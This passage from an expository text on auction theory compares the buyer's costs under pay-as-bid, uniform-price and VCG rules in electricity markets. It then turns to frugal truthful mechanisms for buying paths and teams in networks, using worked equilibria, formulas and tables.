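So far, the proof allows the two worst-case prices to be equal. In the opening market they are, since both rules have an equilibrium at 4. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that pay-as-bid is strictly cheaper in the worst case if the seller with the largest b-low meets three conditions:

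- It can't cover the whole demand alone.
- Its b-high is more than one step above its b-low.
- Every other seller's b-low is at least two steps lower.

(A remark in the paper states this inequality the wrong way round, with uniform pricing as the cheaper rule, but the theorem and its proof are clear.)

The second condition fails when the seller can set a high price and still sell its full capacity. In one of the paper's examples, four sellers with zero costs can each supply exactly a quarter of the demand, and a small fifth seller has a cost of 600. Each zero-cost seller can ask for 600 without losing any sales, so none gains by undercutting, and the worst price is the same under both rules. The authors regard such exact matches as rare, since a small random change in the capacities would remove them.

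When the conditions hold, the price is lower because the seller with the largest b-low, call it seller i, must be willing to bid high. At its b-high, it earns at most Gᵢ + sᵢ. If it could earn more at some lower bid α, it would never bid so high. The chance that it would sell its full capacity at α therefore can't exceed

(Gᵢ/sᵢ + 1) / (α − cᵢ)

Whenever seller i would not sell everything at α, its rivals must be offering at least 1 − sᵢ units at or below α. So the buyer often gets those units of energy for much less than the highest bid.

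The resulting bound on the total bill can be loose. Suppose two sellers have zero costs and capacities of 3/4 and 1/2, with a cap of 100. Their b-lows are 67 and 50, so all three conditions hold, and the bound in Caragiannis and colleagues is 98.6. The exact two-seller formulas in Fabra and colleagues, which allow any price as a bid, give a total of 83.3. Seller 1 earns 50 and seller 2 earns 33.3, and seller 1 bids 100 a third of the time. If the same total capacity were split equally, the buyer would pay 75. Uniform pricing has a pure equilibrium at 100 in both cases.

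### Four equal sellers

The difference is easiest to see when all sellers are identical. Suppose four sellers have zero costs and a capacity of 0.3 each, and the cap is 800. Any three of them can supply 0.9, so the buyer always needs at least 0.1 from the fourth. A seller can be sure of earning 80 by bidding 800. Its b-high is 800 and its b-low is 267. All four sellers have the same b-low, so they fail the third condition above, and any strict difference between the rules would have to be shown by direct calculation.

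Caragiannis and colleagues simulate this market but don't calculate its equilibrium. We can do so by letting sellers bid any price, not just whole numbers, and looking for an equilibrium in which all four use the same probability distribution. Let F(p) be the chance that a seller bids below p. A seller that bids p sells its full 0.3 unless all three rivals bid less, which happens with probability F(p)³. In that case it sells only 0.1. To be willing to bid at random, it must earn the same 80 at every price it might choose:

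p · (0.3 − 0.2 · F(p)³) = 80

Rearranging gives

F(p)³ = 1.5 − 400/p, for p between 266.7 and 800

The right-hand side rises from 0 at the bottom of this range to 1 at the top. No seller gains by bidding below 266.7, since it would already sell everything at that price.

Each seller earns 80, and since costs are zero, the buyer pays 320 in total. Half of all bids are below about 291, and only about a fifth are above 400. The highest of the four bids exceeds 400 in about 60% of auctions, but the buyer gets only a tenth of its energy at that highest bid. The highest accepted bid alone therefore makes this market look much more expensive than it is.

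With whole-number bids, any other equilibrium costs the buyer at most slightly more. Among the sellers that use the highest bid anyone makes, consider the one that loses any tie there. At that bid it sells only 0.1, so it earns at most 80, and since it can guarantee itself 80, it earns exactly that. If one of its rivals never bid below 268, this seller could bid 267, be sure of selling its full 0.3, and earn 80.1 instead. So each rival must sometimes bid 267 or less, which earns it at most 0.3 · 267 = 80.1. Adding up the four profits gives a worst-case equilibrium price between 320 and 320.3.

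Under uniform pricing, there is an equilibrium in which one seller bids 800, the other three bid 0, and the buyer pays 800. The high bidder earns 80 and the others earn 240 each, so every seller would rather someone else made the high bid. That may make the equilibrium harder to reach in practice, although the learning programs that Caragiannis and colleagues simulate do reach this price.

### How spare capacity changes the price

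For two sellers with capacities of 3/4 and a cap of 800, the formula in Fabra and colleagues gives F(p) = 1.5 − 400/p over the same range of prices. The right-hand side is the same as in the formula for F(p)³ because the seller that bids highest sells a third of its capacity in both markets. The four-seller formula has a cube because a seller bids highest only if all its rivals bid lower, and it has three rivals instead of one. Sellers therefore tend to bid lower in the four-seller market. The total bill is 320 with four sellers and 400 with two, even though the two-seller market has more spare capacity.

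Fabra and colleagues also give a formula for any number of equal sellers with zero costs. Let there be S sellers, each with capacity k. If S − 1 of them can't cover a demand of 1, the pay-as-bid price is

M · S · (1 − (S − 1) · k)

This is the number of sellers times the fallback profit of each. For four sellers and a cap of 800, it gives the following prices, shown next to the price in the pure equilibria of uniform pricing:

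| Capacity of each seller | Demand left for the last seller | Pay-as-bid | Uniform price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 800 | 800 |
| 0.28 | 0.16 | 512 | 800 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 320 | 800 |
| 0.32 | 0.04 | 128 | 800 |
| 0.34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pay-as-bid price falls steadily as capacity grows, because a smaller leftover share makes sellers more willing to compete for full sales. The uniform price stays at the cap until any three sellers can cover the demand, then drops to cost. A small amount of new capacity may therefore save the buyer nothing under uniform pricing but a lot under pay-as-bid. Lowering the cap M reduces the price under both rules, since both prices are proportional to M when costs are zero.

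The table overstates the average advantage of pay-as-bid, because demand is sometimes low enough for both rules to give the same price. Fabra and colleagues average over all demand levels between 0 and 1 for two equal sellers whose total capacity just meets maximum demand, and find that payments are a third lower under pay-as-bid. The sellers would need about 40% more capacity to get a similar reduction with uniform pricing.

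Random bidding can also raise production costs when sellers' costs differ, because the less efficient plant will sometimes bid lower and produce first. These examples don't show this because every seller has the same costs. Uniform pricing can have the same problem, since the high bidder may be the efficient plant, which then produces only the remaining demand. Fabra and colleagues find that either rule can have the higher production costs, depending on the sellers' capacities and on which seller bids high under uniform pricing.

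### When sellers don't know the demand

All these comparisons assume that sellers know demand when they bid. That is a reasonable approximation when each hour has its own auction, as in Spain when Fabra and colleagues were writing. It fits less well when one bid must apply for a whole day, as in Australia and in the original market in England and Wales.

Suppose sellers don't know whether demand will be low enough for one of them to cover or high enough to need both. Under uniform pricing, the equilibrium at the cap no longer exists. The low bidder sets the price when demand is low, so it no longer wants to bid zero. But once it bids higher, the other seller has a reason to undercut it. Uniform pricing and pay-as-bid then both have only mixed equilibria, and Fabra and colleagues show that expected payments are the same under both rules for two sellers with equal costs and capacities.

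For example, take the two sellers with capacities of 3/4 and a cap of 800, and let demand be 1/2 or 1 with equal probability. If the sellers know demand before they bid, the buyer pays an average of 400 under uniform pricing and 200 under pay-as-bid. If they have to bid first, the buyer pays an average of 200 under both. In this case, uncertainty about demand removes the advantage of pay-as-bid by making uniform pricing cheaper.

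## What determines whether VCG or pay-as-bid is dearer?

With four equal zero-cost sellers of capacity 0.3 and a cap of 800, the buyer pays 320 under pay-as-bid. It pays the same under VCG if sellers bid truthfully. If any one seller were absent, the buyer would fall 0.1 short of its demand. It values that shortfall at 800 per unit, so each seller receives 80.

VCG and pay-as-bid payments are equal for any number of equal sellers with zero costs. VCG pays each seller the value of the demand that the others can't cover. This equals the seller's fallback profit, which is all it earns under pay-as-bid.

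The two rules differ when the sellers are unequal or some of their capacity is harder to replace than the rest. The VCG prices below assume truthful bids, because VCG's other equilibria can cost the buyer far more.

### The area and the rectangle

Suppose two sellers with zero costs can each supply half the demand, and a backup seller can supply a quarter at a cost of 60 per unit. The cap is 100, and the cheap sellers win ties. If one cheap seller dropped out, the buyer could replace half of that seller's energy at 60 per unit and would have to go without the rest, which counts as a cost of 100 per unit.

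VCG pays each cheap seller that whole replacement cost, 60 · 1/4 + 100 · 1/4 = 40, so the buyer pays 80 in total.

Under pay-as-bid, a cheap seller must choose one price for all its energy. It earns 30 by selling its full half unit at 60, but only 25 by bidding 100, because it then loses half its sales to the backup seller. If all three sellers bid 60, none gains by changing its bid, and the buyer pays 60. The bounds in the previous section put every pay-as-bid equilibrium in this market between 59 and 61, so VCG costs the buyer about a third more.

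We can graph the replacement cost of each unit that a cheap seller supplies, with the units ordered along the horizontal axis from most to least expensive to replace. The curve starts at 100 and steps down to 60 halfway along. VCG pays the seller the area under the curve. A seller that charges a single price p sells only the units that cost at least p to replace, so its revenue is the area of a rectangle under the curve. The largest such rectangle is the most it can earn against truthful rivals, which is the fallback profit G from the previous section. If the seller has a positive cost, we measure heights from that cost instead of zero, and the areas are profits.

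If every unit of a seller's energy cost rivals the same amount to replace, the area would be a rectangle. It is also a rectangle for the four equal sellers, because rivals cannot replace a third of each seller's capacity and can replace the rest at no cost.

Each seller earns at least its rectangle under either rule. VCG adds whatever area lies outside it. Pay-as-bid can also add something, because rivals bid above their costs, which lets a seller earn more than it could against truthful rivals. Pay-as-bid may also waste money on production if a less efficient plant wins. Putting these together,

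VCG bill − pay-as-bid bill = (area outside the rectangles) − (pay-as-bid profits above the rectangles) − (wasted production cost)

In the opening market, with costs of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the three winning sellers' rectangles have areas of 3/4, 5/6 and 1/6, or 7/4 in total. The sellers' VCG profits add up to 2, so 1/4 lies outside the rectangles. When everyone bids 3 under pay-as-bid, profits add up to 13/6, which is 5/12 more than the rectangles' total area. No production cost is wasted, so VCG is cheaper by 5/12 − 1/4 = 1/6.

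### A logarithmic limit

How much area can lie outside the rectangle? The following limit is our own calculation. Take a zero-cost seller with capacity s, and let v(x) be the replacement cost at distance x along the horizontal axis. By bidding v(x), the seller could sell at least x units and earn at least x · v(x). Since G is the most it can earn with one price, v(x) can't be higher than G/x. It also can't be higher than the cap M. The area is therefore at most

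∫₀ˢ min(M, G/x) dx

The cap is the lower of the two limits until x reaches G/M, and this stretch contributes G. The rest contributes G · ln(sM/G), so

VCG payment ≤ G · (1 + ln(sM/G))

Here sM is what the seller would earn by selling its whole capacity at the cap. In the market with the backup seller, G is 30 and sM is 50, so the limit is 45.3, while the actual payment is 40. Even if sM were a thousand times G, the seller's VCG payment would be at most 7.9 times its rectangle.

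The payment reaches this limit when the curve follows G/x below the cap. A seller who must set a single price then earns the same revenue anywhere along that stretch, whether by selling a little at a high price or everything at a low one. VCG instead pays the high price for the units that are hard to replace and the low price for the others.

### A hundred cheap sellers

Caragiannis and colleagues construct a market with almost exactly this curve. It has k zero-cost sellers, each with a capacity of 1/k, so together they just cover the demand. There are also k − 1 backup sellers with rising costs that depend on a number δ. With δ = 3 and k = 100, if one zero-cost seller dropped out, the buyer could replace half of its energy at 3 per unit, another sixth at 4, a twelfth at 7, a twentieth at 10, and so on. The last hundredth would have no replacement and would count at the cap of 298.

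A cheap seller that bids 3 sells everything. If it bids more, it loses sales almost in proportion. At 7, for example, it sells only a third of its capacity, earning as much as if it sold everything at 2.33. In general, the jth backup seller has a cost of δj − 2 for j of 2 or more. A cheap seller that bids that cost sells 1/j of its capacity and earns δ − 2/j per unit of capacity, which is always less than δ. Its b-high is therefore at most δ + 1, and so is the price in every pay-as-bid equilibrium. Caragiannis and colleagues argue that the same limit applies to uniform pricing.

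For VCG, we add up the replacement costs per unit of a cheap seller's capacity:

δ/2 + Σ (δj − 2)/(j(j + 1)) + (δk − 2)/k, with j running from 2 to k − 1

The terms containing δ add up to δ · Hₖ, where Hₖ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k is the kth harmonic number. The remaining terms add up to −1. The VCG unit price is therefore δ · Hₖ − 1, which grows roughly with the logarithm of k.

| Cheap sellers (k) | Cap | Pay-as-bid, at most | VCG | Logarithmic limit |
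|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 | 4 | 7.8 | 9.7 |
| 100 | 298 | 4 | 14.6 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 2,998 | 4 | 21.5 | 23.7 |

With a hundred cheap sellers, VCG costs more than 3.5 times as much as the worst pay-as-bid equilibrium. Production costs nothing in either case, so the whole difference is profit for the sellers.

The market is contrived, because the cap has to rise with the number of sellers and about a fifth of each seller's VCG payment comes from the last hundredth of its capacity. A cap of 10 would lower the VCG price from 14.6 to 5.25, while the limit for pay-as-bid would still be 4. But the basic pattern already appears in the market with one backup seller. VCG is relatively expensive when most of a seller's output is easy to replace and a small part is very hard to replace.

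### When sellers can offer packages

Sellers under pay-as-bid lose the area outside the rectangle because they have to sell everything at one price. Suppose a cheap seller in the market with the backup seller could offer its half unit as an all-or-nothing package for 40. The buyer couldn't replace that energy for less, so it would accept. If both cheap sellers did this, the buyer would pay 80, the same as under VCG.

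Anderson, Chen and Shao (2019), in *Capacity Games with Supply Function Competition*, prove a general version of this. In their model, a buyer reserves capacity before it knows its demand, and sellers who know one another's costs can offer almost any schedule of payments. The buyer pays what the sellers ask. In equilibrium, each seller's profit equals the amount its presence adds to the total profit of the buyer and sellers, which is also its profit under VCG. The sellers don't bid truthfully, but the buyer still chooses the efficient capacities.

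The result requires *submodularity*, meaning that a seller's contribution never rises when another seller joins the market. Anderson and colleagues show that submodularity always holds with two sellers. With more sellers, it holds if each seller's cost of reserving an extra unit never falls and its cost of delivering a unit is constant. They also find that the buyer is worse off than in an earlier model where sellers could only offer fixed prices per unit.

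Fabra and colleagues find that the single-price equilibrium survives when sellers can bid several price steps. This is consistent with the result above, because the buyer in an ordinary electricity auction takes a seller's cheapest units first, so the price steps can only rise. To capture the whole area, a seller would have to charge the most for its first units and less for later ones, as with a quantity discount. The advantage of pay-as-bid in these markets therefore depends partly on the format of the bids, and a buyer who allowed package bids could lose it.

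### When one seller is larger

VCG is cheaper in the next market. Two sellers have zero costs and capacities of 0.9 and 0.6, and they can bid any price up to a cap of 1. The buyer would be 0.4 short without seller 1 and 0.1 short without seller 2, so VCG pays the sellers 0.4 and 0.1, or 0.5 in total. Each seller could earn the same amount by bidding 1 against a truthful rival, so there is no area outside the rectangles.

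Under pay-as-bid, seller 1 can be sure of earning 0.4, so it never bids below 0.4/0.9 = 4/9. Seller 2 can then bid just under 4/9, sell all of its 0.6 and earn almost 4/15, much more than the 0.1 it could earn against a truthful rival.

As in the earlier market with two equal sellers, there is no pure equilibrium. Let F₁(p) and F₂(p) be the chances that seller 1 and seller 2 bid below p. The lower bidder sells its full capacity, and the higher bidder sells half a unit less than its own capacity. Each seller must again earn the same amount at every price it might choose:

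- seller 1: p · (0.9 − 0.5 · F₂(p)) = 0.4
- seller 2: p · (0.6 − 0.5 · F₁(p)) = 4/15

Solving these gives

- F₁(p) = 6/5 − 8/(15p)
- F₂(p) = 9/5 − 4/(5p)

for prices from 4/9 up to the cap. Both chances are 0 at 4/9. As p approaches 1, F₂ rises to 1 but F₁ only reaches 2/3, so seller 1 bids exactly 1 in the remaining third of cases. Bidding below 4/9 gains nothing, because either seller already sells its full capacity at that price.

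Fabra and colleagues give general two-seller formulas that yield the same distributions, and they prove that the equilibrium is unique. The buyer pays 0.4 + 4/15 = 2/3, a third more than under VCG.

The large seller earns 0.4 under both rules. The extra money paid under pay-as-bid goes to the small seller, which benefits from the large seller's reluctance to bid low. Under VCG, the small seller doesn't benefit from the large seller's market power, because its payment is calculated from the large seller's true cost.

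For any two zero-cost sellers with capacities s₁ ≥ s₂, neither above 1 but more than 1 in total, the same steps give

pay-as-bid bill − VCG bill = M · (s₁ − s₂) · (s₁ + s₂ − 1) / s₁

This is never negative, and it is zero only if the capacities are equal. In the next table, total capacity stays at 1.5 while some of it shifts from one seller to the other.

| Capacities | VCG | Pay-as-bid | Uniform price (pure equilibria) |
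|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.80 and 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |

The VCG bill stays the same because it depends only on the sum of the two shortfalls, (1 − s₁) and (1 − s₂), and one rises by as much as the other falls. A regulator that forced the large seller to sell some plants to the small one would save the buyer money under pay-as-bid but not under VCG.

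VCG isn't always this insensitive. Fabra and colleagues average over all demand levels up to a total capacity of 1. With capacities of 0.8 and 0.2, they get 0.40 for pay-as-bid and 0.48 for uniform pricing. The corresponding VCG average is 0.34, up from 0.25 when the capacities are equal, because the small seller can't replace much of the large seller's supply even when demand is moderate.

### When costs differ

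Unequal costs can also make pay-as-bid more expensive, even when capacities are equal. Suppose both sellers have a capacity of 0.75, their costs are 0 and 0.2, and the cap is 1. VCG pays the cheaper seller 0.35 and the other 0.25, a total of 0.60. Their profits are 0.35 and 0.20.

By the formulas in Fabra and colleagues, the sellers earn the same profits under pay-as-bid as under VCG. But under pay-as-bid both sellers randomize their bids, and about 36% of the time the seller with higher costs bids lower. It then supplies 0.75 instead of 0.25, which raises production costs by 0.1. On average this adds about 0.036 to the buyer's bill, bringing it to roughly 0.636, and accounts for the entire difference between the two rules in this market.

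Neither rule is cheaper in every market. Pay-as-bid is cheaper when the replacement-cost curve has a high, narrow peak and the sellers are otherwise similar. VCG is cheaper when one seller is much harder to replace than its rivals, or when random bids often put the wrong plant first. Fabra, von der Fehr and Harbord (2002), in *Modeling Electricity Auctions*, also find no general ranking when they weigh efficiency against payments, but they conclude that a regulator who cared only about consumers should probably never choose uniform pricing.

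### What the cap does

In all these markets, M is both the cap on bids and the value of unmet demand, though a regulator could set the two separately. Fabra and colleagues point out that VCG needs a value for unmet demand whenever the remaining sellers can't cover the demand, and that for fixed demand this value should be the most consumers would be willing to pay.

If the regulator caps bids at 800 but values unmet demand at 8,000 per unit, pay-as-bid still costs 320 in the market with four equal sellers, while VCG now costs 3,200. The equality at the start of this section therefore depends on setting the bid cap equal to the value of unmet demand.

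Removing the cap on bids can make pay-as-bid the dearer format instead. *At What Cost?* (2026), a paper on first-price procurement, shows that sellers' equilibrium profits can then be arbitrarily large. It builds on a 1999 result by the economists Michael Baye and John Morgan, which is easy to check with two sellers who have no costs and can each meet the whole demand. Suppose each seller bids at random, with probability 50/b of bidding above any price b from 50 upwards. A seller that bids b then wins with probability 50/b and earns 50 on average, whatever b is. Neither can do better, and the buyer pays an average of 100 for energy that costs nothing to produce. The same argument works with any other positive number in place of 50.

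A cap eliminates this equilibrium because the sellers would have to lower their highest bids to the cap or below, and a seller could then gain by undercutting any large concentration of bids there. The truthful VCG price in this market is 0 with or without a cap, because either seller can fully replace the other.

### Why no rule strongly dominates

Caragiannis and colleagues prove that no rule strongly dominates pay-as-bid, uniform pricing or VCG. The theorem covers any rule that buys exactly the quantity demanded and pays each seller at least its bid, however it divides the sales among sellers.

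The proof needs only the market with two zero-cost sellers who can each meet the whole demand. All three rules have an equilibrium at a price of 0 there. A strongly dominant rule would therefore need a price of 0 in all its equilibria in that market, but Caragiannis and colleagues show that every rule has at least one equilibrium in which the buyer pays something.

The proof first gives both sellers a tiny cost, ε. The rule has some equilibrium in this new market, and the buyer must pay a positive amount in it because nobody would sell at a loss. As ε shrinks towards zero, some sequence of these equilibria approaches a limit. This limit is an equilibrium of the original market because small changes in cost have only small effects on profits. But the payment might shrink to zero along with ε.

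It can't do so if each seller still sometimes bids 1 or more in the limit, because both will then sometimes bid that much at the same time, and the buyer will have to pay at least 1.

The harder case is when one seller, A, always bids 0 in the limit. While ε is positive, A must recover its cost, so some of seller B's bids must lead to a positive payment for A when A bids 0. These bids may become rarer as ε shrinks, so the average payment could vanish. The proof therefore changes B's strategy so that B makes only these bids, in the same proportions as before. Seller A now always receives at least μ, the smallest positive payment the rule can make to it. With whole-number bids and a cap, there are finitely many possible payments, so μ doesn't shrink with ε.

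The new strategies are still very close to an equilibrium:

- Seller A has no reason to move away from 0. The change only removed bids by B against which 0 earned A nothing, and against which a higher bid would have earned at least as much.
- Seller B was already choosing best replies to a rival that almost always bids 0. The same bids are nearly best replies to a rival that always does, and the error disappears in the limit.

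The limit is therefore an exact equilibrium with a payment of at least μ. A separate argument covers the case in which A sells nothing. The VCG equilibrium at the cap, described earlier, works the same way.

The theorem is only weak support for the three rules, because a rule needs just one good equilibrium in one market to pass its test. For example, a terrible rule could accept the lowest bids, pay nothing for a bid of 0 and pay the cap M for any other accepted bid. When all sellers have positive costs, none will sell at 0, so the buyer always pays M. But if two sellers have zero costs, it is an equilibrium for both to bid 0, because either would lose the sale by asking for more. The same proof then shows that no rule strongly dominates this one either.

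The price difference that the theorem relies on can also be tiny. In the two-seller market, the worst pay-as-bid price is 1 and the best is 0, a difference of one bid step, which could be a penny.

The proof also includes VCG equilibria with weakly dominated bids. With truthful bids, the VCG price in the two-seller market is 0, so we need a different market to show that VCG doesn't strongly dominate pay-as-bid. The market with a hundred cheap sellers is one example, since VCG costs 14.6 there and pay-as-bid never costs more than 4. The market with capacities of 0.9 and 0.6 shows that pay-as-bid doesn't strongly dominate truthful VCG, since the only pay-as-bid equilibrium costs 2/3 and VCG costs 1/2. Both gaps would remain if sellers could bid in smaller steps.

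## When does insisting on truthfulness make the buyer overpay?

An electricity buyer can replace one seller's output with a little from each of several others. Many buyers can't do this because they need a particular combination of services and must buy each one whole or not at all. For example, a company that wants to send data across a network needs an unbroken path of links, and each link may have a different owner.

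Suppose a buyer needs one of two paths through a network. One has 100 links, each with a different owner and each free to use, and the other is a single link that costs 1. If sellers bid truthfully, VCG buys the 100-link path. If any one of those links were missing, the buyer would have to use the other path, so VCG pays each owner 1, or 100 in total. Chen, Elkind and colleagues (2009) use this kind of example in *Frugal Mechanism Design via Spectral Techniques* to show how much VCG can overpay.

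Archer and Tardos (2002) observed in *Frugal path mechanisms* that VCG can pay many times the cost of the cheapest path even if the alternative costs only slightly more. Suppose the cheapest path has 100 links that each cost 1, and the alternative path costs 110. Each owner could have bid 11 and still won if the others bid 1, so VCG pays each owner 11. The total is 1,100, ten times the cost of the alternative.

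### A benchmark for overpayment

The winners' own costs are too strict a standard for judging overpayment, because even with two bidders for a single job, a truthful rule may have to pay arbitrarily many times the cheaper seller's cost. The natural standard for a single job is the second-lowest cost. Archer and Tardos extended this idea to teams by comparing payments with the cost of the cheapest team that shares no member with the winning team.

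But such a team may not exist. Suppose a buyer needs a route from A to D, and the links AB, BC and CD cost 2, 1 and 2. Two bypasses, AC and BD, cost 5 each. The buyer can do without any one of the three cheap links, but every route uses at least one of them.

Karlin, Kempe and Tamir (2005), in *Beyond VCG*, proposed a benchmark that works whenever the market is *monopoly-free*, meaning that no seller belongs to every workable team. They modelled it on the cheapest equilibrium of a pay-as-bid auction. Let S be the cheapest team at the sellers' real costs. The benchmark gives each member e of S a bid bₑ that meets three conditions:

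- No winner bids below its cost, so bₑ ≥ cₑ.
- S stays the cheapest choice if everyone else bids their costs. For any other team T, the winners that T leaves out ask for no more in total than their replacements in T cost.
- No winner could ask for more. For each winner, some team without it would cost the buyer exactly as much as S.

The benchmark, ν(c), is the smallest total of such bids. The *frugality ratio* of a truthful rule is the largest value of

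total payment / ν(c)

over all possible costs c.

In the example with bypasses, the second condition limits the combined bids for AB and BC, and for BC and CD, to 5 each. The third condition requires both totals to equal 5. The bids with the lowest total that satisfy these conditions are 2, 3 and 2, so the benchmark is 7. VCG pays 4, 3 and 4, or 11 in total. For the 100-link path, the owners' bids can't add up to more than 1, so the benchmark is 1 and VCG pays 100 times as much.

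### Why VCG never pays less than the benchmark

Karlin and colleagues prove that VCG pays each winner at least its benchmark bid. Suppose seller e drops out, and let T be the cheapest team without it. Call the total cost of the new members X. Switching to T may also make some other winners unnecessary, and we can call that group Y. The VCG payment to seller e is then

pₑ = X − (costs of Y)

By the second condition, seller e and the sellers in Y ask for at most X in total. So

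bₑ ≤ X − (bids of Y) ≤ X − (costs of Y) = pₑ

The last inequality holds because no winner bids below its cost. (The proof printed in the paper compares the two complete teams, and that step can fail if they share a member who bids above its cost. Leaving out the shared members fixes this.)

The proof also shows that the buyer overpays because VCG calculates each winner's payment as if the other winners asked only for their costs. On the 100-link path, the owners share a margin of 1 under the benchmark, but each receives the whole margin under VCG.

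### When there is no overpayment

VCG pays exactly the benchmark if the buyer can always replace winners one at a time. This means that for any two workable teams S and T, the members found only in S can be paired with the members found only in T so that replacing any one of these members of S with its partner produces another workable team. Workable teams with this exchange property are called the *bases* of a *matroid*.

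Karlin and colleagues prove that VCG has a frugality ratio of 1 if and only if the workable teams are the bases of a monopoly-free matroid. For the "if" part, they start with a winner and the team T that stops it from asking for more. They pair each winner that T leaves out with a member of T that could replace it in a workable team, so each of these winners bids at most its partner's cost. These bids add up to the partners' total cost, so each bid equals its partner's cost. VCG can't pay a winner more than its partner's cost, because the buyer could make that swap instead.

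The "only if" part follows from choosing costs that make VCG pay more than the benchmark whenever the exchange property fails. Suppose a smaller team T could replace a larger team S. Let the members of S cost nothing, let the other members of T cost 1 each, and make everyone else very expensive. VCG pays at least 1 to each winner outside T, but the benchmark pays those winners, in total, no more than the cost of their replacements, who are fewer. If all teams are the same size but the pairing is impossible, some group of winners shares too few one-for-one replacements. If those replacements cost 2 each, VCG again pays more than the benchmark.

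If each seller has one identical unit and the buyer needs k, any seller can replace any other, so the exchange property holds. VCG pays every winner the (k + 1)th lowest cost. If the costs are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9 and the buyer needs three units, each winner receives 7. The benchmark is also 7 for each winner, so the buyer doesn't overpay. The logarithmic gap with divisible supply is consistent with this, because each seller there had many units and had to charge the same price for all of them.

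A large total payment isn't necessarily an overpayment by this standard. Suppose a buyer wants to connect n towns that lie on a ring of n links, where one link costs 1 and the rest cost nothing. The buyer needs n − 1 links and can replace any free link with the one that costs 1. VCG pays n − 1 in total, which equals the benchmark because each owner of a free link can safely ask for 1. But on the 100-link path, the rival replaces all the links at once, so the owners' combined bids can't exceed 1.

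Identical units can fail to satisfy the exchange property if sellers offer them in blocks of different sizes. Suppose the Swiss grid operator, which must accept reserve offers whole, needs 800 megawatts. Four plants offer 200 megawatts each at no cost, and a fifth offers 800 megawatts at a cost of 1. If any one of the small plants were missing, the operator would need the large one. VCG therefore pays each small plant 1, or 4 in total, while the benchmark is 1.

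### What any truthful rule must pay

By Holmström's theorem, a truthful rule that pays losers nothing and costs less than VCG must sometimes choose a more expensive team. Such a rule must be *monotone*, meaning that a losing seller can never win by raising its bid. It must also pay each winner the highest bid at which that seller would still have won.

These requirements limit how much any truthful rule can save. The argument by Karlin and colleagues is especially short when a path of m links competes with a single rival link. Let φ be the frugality ratio of an arbitrary truthful rule. Let aᵢ be the highest bid with which the owner of link i can still win when the rival bids 1 and the other m − 1 owners bid 0.

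- If the path costs nothing and the rival costs 1, the rule pays a₁ + … + aₘ. The benchmark is 1, so this sum is at most φ, and at least one aᵢ is no higher than φ/m.
- Now let that link cost slightly more than φ/m, and let everything else cost nothing, including the rival. The rival would have won even with a bid of 1, so the rule must pay it at least 1. The benchmark is only slightly above φ/m, which makes the ratio close to m/φ.

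So φ must be at least m/φ, and therefore at least √m. For a 100-link path, the buyer can pay ten times the benchmark even under the best truthful rule.

Karlin and colleagues also found a rule that reaches this limit. It multiplies each path's total bid by the square root of the path's number of links, then chooses the path with the lower result. The 100-link path wins only if its bids total at most a tenth of the rival's bid. The table shows the results when the rival costs 1 and one link on the long path has a positive cost. The benchmark is 1 in every row.

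| Cost of that link | VCG pays | Square-root rule buys | Square-root rule pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | long path | 10 |
| 0.05 | 95.05 | long path | 5.05 |
| 0.20 | 80.20 | rival | 2 |
| 0.90 | 10.90 | rival | 9 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | rival | 9.90 |

The square-root rule usually saves the buyer a lot, though not in the last row. It can also waste resources. In the third row, it buys a connection that costs 1 to provide when another would have cost 0.20. In the worst case, it chooses a path that costs almost ten times as much as the other.

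If both paths are equally long, the square-root rule is the same as VCG. In *Frugality in Path Auctions*, Elkind, Sahai and Steiglitz prove that every truthful rule can be very expensive in this case. Suppose there are two separate ten-link paths, and every link costs 10 except one on each path, which costs 11. There are 100 ways to choose the two links that cost 11, and in each case one path loses. Since there are only 20 links, at least one must be the 11-cost link on the losing path in five or more cases.

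If only that link costs 11, the other path wins by monotonicity, and at least five of its owners could have asked for 1 more without losing. The rule therefore pays at least 105, although the two paths cost only 100 and 101. In general, for a winning path P, a slightly more expensive separate path Q, and k links on the shorter of the two, any truthful rule can be made to pay at least

c(P) + ½k · (c(Q) − c(P))

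The bound also holds on average for a rule that picks at random among truthful rules. Chen and colleagues later showed that for two separate paths with s₁ and s₂ links, the frugality ratio of essentially any truthful rule is at least √(s₁s₂). The square-root rule is therefore the best possible for two separate paths, and so is VCG if the paths are equally long.

### Larger networks and weaker promises

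Karlin and colleagues extend their rule to networks where paths can cross. Among all pairs of paths that share no link, they keep the pair with the lowest total bid and discard the rest of the network. They then apply the square-root comparison to each stretch between the points where the two paths meet. On any monopoly-free network, the frugality ratio is at most 2√2 times the lowest ratio any truthful rule can achieve, and Chen and colleagues reduce this factor to 2.

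Chen and colleagues also handle buyers who need k separate paths. They keep the cheapest k + 1 paths and draw a graph that joins two sellers whenever the buyer needs at least one of them. They give each seller a weight so that its neighbours' weights add up to α times its own weight, with the same α for every seller. (α is the graph's largest eigenvalue.) The rule divides each seller's bid by its weight before choosing the winners. If α is the largest such value for the network, the rule's frugality ratio is at most α(k + 1)/k, and almost no truthful rule can achieve a ratio below α/k.

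*Frugal and Truthful Auctions for Vertex Covers, Flows, and Cuts* (Kempe, Salek and Moore, 2018) uses similar weights for a buyer who wants to monitor every link of a network by placing devices at its nodes. If the buyer leaves out one node, it must hire all of that node's neighbours, so there is very little competition. The paper's rule has the best possible ratio by its version of the benchmark, but it may be too slow to compute for large networks.

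These are worst cases, and typical overpayments may be much smaller. In *First-Price Procurement Auctions*, Immorlica, Karger and colleagues cite measurements of the internet's structure that found relatively low average overpayments under VCG. A buyer who knows how costs are distributed can also pay less than under VCG without giving up truthfulness. Elkind, Sahai and Steiglitz find that under some natural cost distributions, VCG pays about √n times the actual cost, where n is the number of links. The best rule for those distributions, which is also truthful, exceeds the actual cost by at most a logarithmic factor.

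*Willy Wonka Mechanisms* (Archbold, de Keijzer and Ventre, 2024) weakens the truthfulness requirement instead. It assumes that a seller compares honest and false bids only by their best and worst outcomes. The payment rule mostly pays sellers their own bids, but each seller has some chance of a "golden ticket", a set of rival bids at which it would receive the highest possible payment. This makes the best outcome of an honest bid at least as good as that of a false one, and the buyer never pays more than twice the cost of the second-best team. But a seller who can estimate its rivals' bids may still gain by asking for more than its cost.

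### Why the benchmark doesn't predict pay-as-bid prices

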